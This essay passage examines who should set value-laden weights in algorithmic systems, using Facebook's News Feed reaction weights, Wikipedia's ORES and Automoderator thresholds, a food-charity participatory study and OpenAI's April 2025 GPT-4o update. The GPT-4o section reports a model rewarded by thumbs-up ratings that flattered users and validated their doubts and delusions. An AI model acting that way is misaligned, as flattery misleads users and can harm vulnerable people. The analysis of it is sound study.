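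People have objected to this kind of choice at Facebook, OpenAI and Wikipedia. Only OpenAI's case involves a reward for training a language model. Facebook's weights ranked posts, and Wikipedia's thresholds determine when software undoes an edit, but people had to choose those numbers in much the same way.

### Facebook's points for anger

In January 2018 Facebook reorganised its News Feed around "meaningful social interactions". A formula gave points for the interactions a post prompted, and the company arranged the feed to maximise those points. The table combines the figures from *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) and *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* (Metz), which both draw on leaked documents.

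| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction emoji, or a reshare without text | 5 |
| RSVP to an event | 15 or 30 (the two accounts differ) |
| Substantial comment, message or reshare | 30 |

The formula then multiplied the points by 0.5 if the two people only shared a group and by 0.3 if they were strangers.

Staff had little more than a month to choose these numbers. According to Metz, they surveyed over 69,000 users in five countries about which interactions felt meaningful. They also ran experiments that gave some posts extra likes or comments, and used the results to predict how many more posts people would write. The weights therefore partly reflected what kept people posting rather than what they found meaningful.

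Merrill and Oremus (2021) report in *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’* that from 2017 Facebook counted each of its five emoji reactions, including "angry", as much as five likes, on the theory that a reaction showed stronger feeling. Techdirt objects in *Let Me Rewrite That For You* that singling out anger misleads readers, because the engineers gave all the new reactions the same weight. That is a fair point about their motives, but giving love and anger equal weight was still a value judgment, and it was easy to miss because it looked neutral.

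In autumn 2018 Jonah Peretti, head of the publisher BuzzFeed, complained to a Facebook official that the formula favoured divisive posts. A Polish political party told Facebook that the change had led it to increase its share of negative posts from half to 80%. Publishers and parties could see how their own posts performed, but not the weights. Facebook had told the news site Mashable that reactions counted only "a little more than likes". Both objectors had interests of their own, since BuzzFeed depended on Facebook for traffic and a party might like to blame an algorithm for its own attacks.

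Facebook's staff could see the numbers, and in 2019 they found that angry reactions were much more common on misinformation and toxic posts. Some proposed lowering the weights of the reactions most common on such posts, but this required executives to accept that different emotions could have different values. The company canceled a worldwide change at the last minute. The weight of an angry reaction fell from 5 to 4 in 2018, to 1.5 in 2020, and to 0 that September.

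The reasons for the final cut included public relations. In a July 2020 proposal that Metz quotes, staff chose between 0 and 0.5 after asking the communications team which was "more externally defendable". After the cut, Facebook's data scientists found that users saw less misinformation and graphic violence and were just as active. Choosing zero was still a value judgment because, as one employee had pointed out, posts that make people angry may be essential to protests against corrupt governments. Protesters had no more say in the decision than publishers did.

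Another dispute was over a boost for posts that people were likely to share or comment on further down a chain of reshares. Facebook reduced it for civic and health posts in spring 2020, and staff wanted to go further. Hagey and Horwitz report that Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, was open to testing the change but would not launch it if it significantly reduced meaningful social interactions, the same measure that staff were trying to change.

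Even when staff managed to change a number, the change could have little effect. Facebook could halve the score of a harmful post, which worked for an average post with a few hundred points. But Merrill and Oremus report that a few posts scored as much as a billion, so they stayed at the top of the feed even after their scores were halved.

### ChatGPT's flattery

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and the new version flattered users and endorsed their doubts and impulses. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that this and other changes had each looked beneficial alone, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

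OpenAI didn't publish the weights, but invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose the main signal gives an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while user ratings give them 0.5 and 0.9. If the ratings have weight w, the honest answer earns 0.8 + 0.5w and the flattering one earns 0.6 + 0.9w. The flattering answer earns more when w is above 0.5, even though the main signal hasn't changed.

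Some people inside OpenAI had doubts before the launch. According to the company, expert testers found the model slightly "off", but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, the technical term for this kind of flattery, in hands-on testing. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, report a more specific warning. Employees told them that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the model too eager to validate users and set up a chat channel to discuss sycophancy. In both accounts, OpenAI launched the update because it had done well in trials with users.

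OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. Users complained at once, and by Monday the company was restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It then published its explanation and promised that problems with a model's behaviour could block future launches even when the metrics looked good.

This was a fairly successful challenge by the definition above. Users objected, got reasons and saw the model change within days. But OpenAI gave the reasons and made the change voluntarily, and the users had no way to insist on either.

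The remedy was also incomplete, because the restored version was itself sycophantic, Hill and Valentino-DeVries report. OpenAI kept it, they write, because an older version would have been worse at maths, science and coding. They found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Users whose delusions the chatbot confirms may be the least likely to complain about flattery. When OpenAI released the less flattering GPT-5 in August, other users complained that it was cold, and by October the company was offering a choice of personalities. A developer that responds to the loudest complaints can end up alternating between more and less flattering models.

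### Wikipedia's thresholds

Wikipedia's volunteers have much more direct control. *ORES* (Halfaker and Geiger, 2019) describes a service that estimates how likely an edit is to be damaging. Each language community decides how to use the estimate. With a threshold of about 0.3, the English model catches 75% of damaging edits and lets volunteers skip checking 88% of all edits, but nearly four in five flagged edits are harmless. That threshold may suit people who check each flagged edit, but a program that undoes edits automatically needs a far higher one.

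A volunteer on Spanish Wikipedia built such a program, PatruBOT, and set its threshold too low, so it removed good edits. The affected editors first complained to the ORES team, who had not known the bot existed. The Spanish editors then collected examples of its mistakes on a public page, agreed to stop it, and had an administrator block its account. A successor with a higher threshold took over in 2018. The editors needed no permission from the Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that runs Wikipedia's servers.

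Communities have also changed the models behind the scores. A volunteer from Basque Wikipedia thought that a model of article quality gave too much weight to category links, so the ORES team removed that feature. The model then did slightly worse on formal measures, but editors said it matched their idea of quality better.

The Foundation has since built Automoderator, which undoes probable vandalism on wikis that ask for it. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Announce multilingual revert risk model for Automoderator at wikis already using Automoderator* describes an update that would let administrators set any threshold from 0.85 to 1. The update was planned for November 2025 and then postponed to 2026. The Foundation recommends starting high, such as at 0.99. Ukrainian Wikipedia had already switched the tool off after reviewing how often it removed good edits.

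The Foundation keeps some control because it sets the lower limit of 0.85 and the ORES team approves every model it hosts. A community that dislikes the result can still turn Automoderator off.

| | Facebook | GPT-4o | Spanish Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who objected | Publishers, parties and staff | Testers, then users | Editors |
| What they could see | Outsiders saw their own results, and staff saw the weights | The model's answers | The bot's edits and code |
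| What changed | The angry weight fell from 5 to 0 over about three years | OpenAI restored the previous version within days | Editors stopped the bot, and its successor had a higher threshold |
| Who decided | Executives | OpenAI | Editors, by consensus |

Users could easily notice flattery in a single conversation, and editors could easily notice that an edit had disappeared. Facebook's users couldn't tell from one angry post that a formula had promoted it, which may help explain why change took so long. Blocking one bot is also much easier than changing a system that earns most of a company's revenue.

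### Asking people before choosing the number

Most of these objections came after the harm. *WeBuildAI*, a 2019 study by Min Kyung Lee and colleagues, involved the affected people earlier. The researchers worked with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity that sends donated food to local organisations. The charity had to decide, for example, whether food should go to the nearest organisation or to one in a poorer area further away.

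Donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and the charity's staff each chose between pairs of hypothetical recipients. Software learned a scoring rule from each person's choices. People could also write their own rule and pick whichever of the two represented them better. For every new donation, each person's rule ranked the possible recipients, and the software combined the rankings by giving more points to higher places. With three recipients, for example, first place would earn 2 points, second place 1 and third place 0.

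The participants felt that the rules represented their beliefs, and the combined system distributed food more fairly. Making the choices also revealed inconsistencies in how the charity had been allocating food. But the participants had to decide how much each group's vote should count, and they gave the charity's staff the most influence. The method therefore moved a value judgment from how to weight distance and poverty to how to weight people's votes. The study was also small and involved only one charity, where everyone broadly wanted the same thing.

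Chatbot developers have tried consultation on a larger scale. After the flattery episode, OpenAI wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it was exploring "broader, democratic feedback" on ChatGPT's default behaviour. In August 2025 it reported on a survey of more than 1,000 people around the world, who ranked possible answers to contested requests. OpenAI compared their rankings with its Model Spec, revised some passages and declined or postponed other changes.

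The survey partly provides the public deliberation that OpenAI's paper on rule-based rewards assumed had already happened. But participants judged answers, and OpenAI decided which of their views to adopt. Revising a principle also does not set the reward weights, so the survey gave the public influence over OpenAI's aims but much less over the weights.

### Who should have the final say

One view is that the developer should decide, because it builds the product, understands the side effects and is responsible for the result. OpenAI takes roughly this position when it writes that interpreting user feedback correctly is "ultimately our responsibility". This works best when unhappy customers can easily leave and nobody else is affected. Facebook, by contrast, affected even Polish voters who had never used it, because they had to live with the politics it encouraged.

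There is also a case for relying on experts. OpenAI's testers sensed a problem that didn't show up in its metrics, and Facebook's data scientists were right that cutting the angry weight would reduce misinformation. In *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports*, Gilbert and colleagues hope that designers of safety-critical systems will become more like civil engineers, with credentials that public authorities certify. They also argue that specifying a reward often "amounts to a decision of public policy", and they want people to be able to challenge design choices in court. Relying on experts is compatible with public challenge if experts predict what each weight will do and someone accountable to the public chooses between the results. A pharmacist can estimate how many overdoses a stricter chatbot would prevent, but has no special authority to decide how many unanswered questions patients should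 accept in return.

The case for democratic input is that the people who live with a trade-off should help set it. The result depends heavily on how a developer collects their views. Thumbs-up ratings are a form of mass public input, and they helped produce flattering answers because they recorded whether someone liked an answer at the time. A person who sees a flattering answer and an honest one side by side, with the risks explained, might choose the honest one.

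Developers can also leave some choices to each user. OpenAI wants users to be able to adjust ChatGPT "to the extent that it is safe and feasible". This suits choices that mainly affect the user, such as the length of an answer, but is less suitable for safety rules, because someone who asks how to make a bomb shouldn't be able to turn down the weight on safety. Someone also has to choose the defaults and limits. And a model may not reliably follow a user's setting, as user-set confidence targets show.

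For the medicines chatbot, dividing the decisions among several groups seems more sensible than giving them all to one. Patients could choose how long the chatbot's answers are, a panel of patients and pharmacists could decide how to balance caution and helpfulness, and the health service could set a minimum safety standard that nobody can switch off.

### Averaging people who disagree

Averaging everyone's preferences doesn't avoid the dispute, because the developer still has to choose what to average. Suppose half the patients can easily reach a doctor and want the chatbot to answer only when it is at least 90% sure, while the other half have no doctor and would accept 50%. Averaging the thresholds gives 70%. Averaging the penalties for a wrong answer that produce those thresholds, 9 and 1, gives a penalty of 5 and a threshold of 83%. Both methods treat every patient equally, but neither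 gives any patient the threshold they asked for.

Some disagreements don't fit on a common scale. Knoks and Slavkovik, in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, distinguish good and bad, which come in degrees, from right and wrong, which don't. One patient may think guessing a dose is very bad but sometimes worth the risk, while another thinks it is simply wrong. Turning the second view into a large penalty misrepresents it, because enough helpfulness could then outweigh the penalty.

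Ruth Chang argues that when reasons don't settle a choice between two options, a person can still choose rationally by committing to one, and that the commitment itself becomes a reason. Goodman concludes that only people can commit to one conception of fairness, which a system can then follow. If Goodman is right, an engineer who picks a weight makes a commitment on behalf of patients who may never have agreed to it. A vote or an accountable panel would at least give those patients a part in making it.

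Developers can let some choices vary between groups of users. Each Wikipedia community sets its own threshold. Editors of Dutch Wikipedia at first opposed a model of article quality, but they approved a trial once they learned that people could opt in. Facebook also had reasons to vary its weights, since users in Myanmar found a "haha" reaction to a serious post insulting. Variation was technically possible when the company had a business reason for it. By September 2018, according to Metz, Facebook was already balancing its formula differently in 11 countries, partly because the original formula was reducing daily use on Android phones in India.

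Giving different users different settings has limits, because some effects are shared. If each Facebook user could choose the weight on anger, publishers would still write for whichever setting reached the most people. Separate settings also make a system harder to test, and a minority may get a version that the developer has barely checked.

### Cost, speed, apathy and capture

Consultation takes time and money. *Automoderator as an Example of Community-Driven Development* (Lo and Walton, 2024) lists translation, interpreters, constant monitoring of discussions and long-term relationships with volunteers. But the ORES team never had more than three paid staff and three volunteers at a time, so a developer with thousands of employees can't easily claim that consultation is unaffordable. Volunteers did much of the work for free, though, and a company might have to pay for it.

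Consulting people can also be too slow for engineers who change weights every day. They could experiment freely and consult people only about the trade-offs in a version they mean to release. Speed matters most when something goes wrong, and engineers can restore an earlier version without consulting the public first. Facebook chose its weights in a month, but its staff spent the next two and a half years arguing about them, so the quick choice saved little time.

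Most people will never want to discuss a reward weight. Lo and Walton warn that those who respond to requests for feedback are self-selected, and that people with money and technical skill can take part more easily. Lack of expertise is another barrier. *PreCall* (2019), which presents a visual tool for choosing ORES thresholds, notes that many of Wikipedia's developers are self-taught volunteers with little knowledge of machine learning. But the Spanish editors didn't need that knowledge to recognise that a bot was deleting good work. People can judge examples more easily than numbers, so Automoderator's team gave volunteers a spreadsheet for comparing their own verdicts on edits with the software's.

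Organised groups may capture a formal process, for instance by flooding a consultation with identical responses. But they already have an advantage when there is no formal process. Jonah Peretti, BuzzFeed's chief executive, could email a senior official at Facebook, and in June 2018 leading Republicans met Facebook executives to complain about the algorithm, while ordinary users could only answer surveys. A public procedure at least lets everyone see who asked for what.

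The health service could reduce capture and self-selection by choosing patients for its panel at random and paying them for their time. When the patient with poor eyesight objects to the 80-word limit, an engineer could rescore saved answers with a 40-word limit and show the panel which facts the shorter answers leave out. The panel would publish its decision and reasons by a fixed date, and the engineer would have to apply the decision. Random selection could still leave out people with rare needs, so the service would also have to invite some of them directly.
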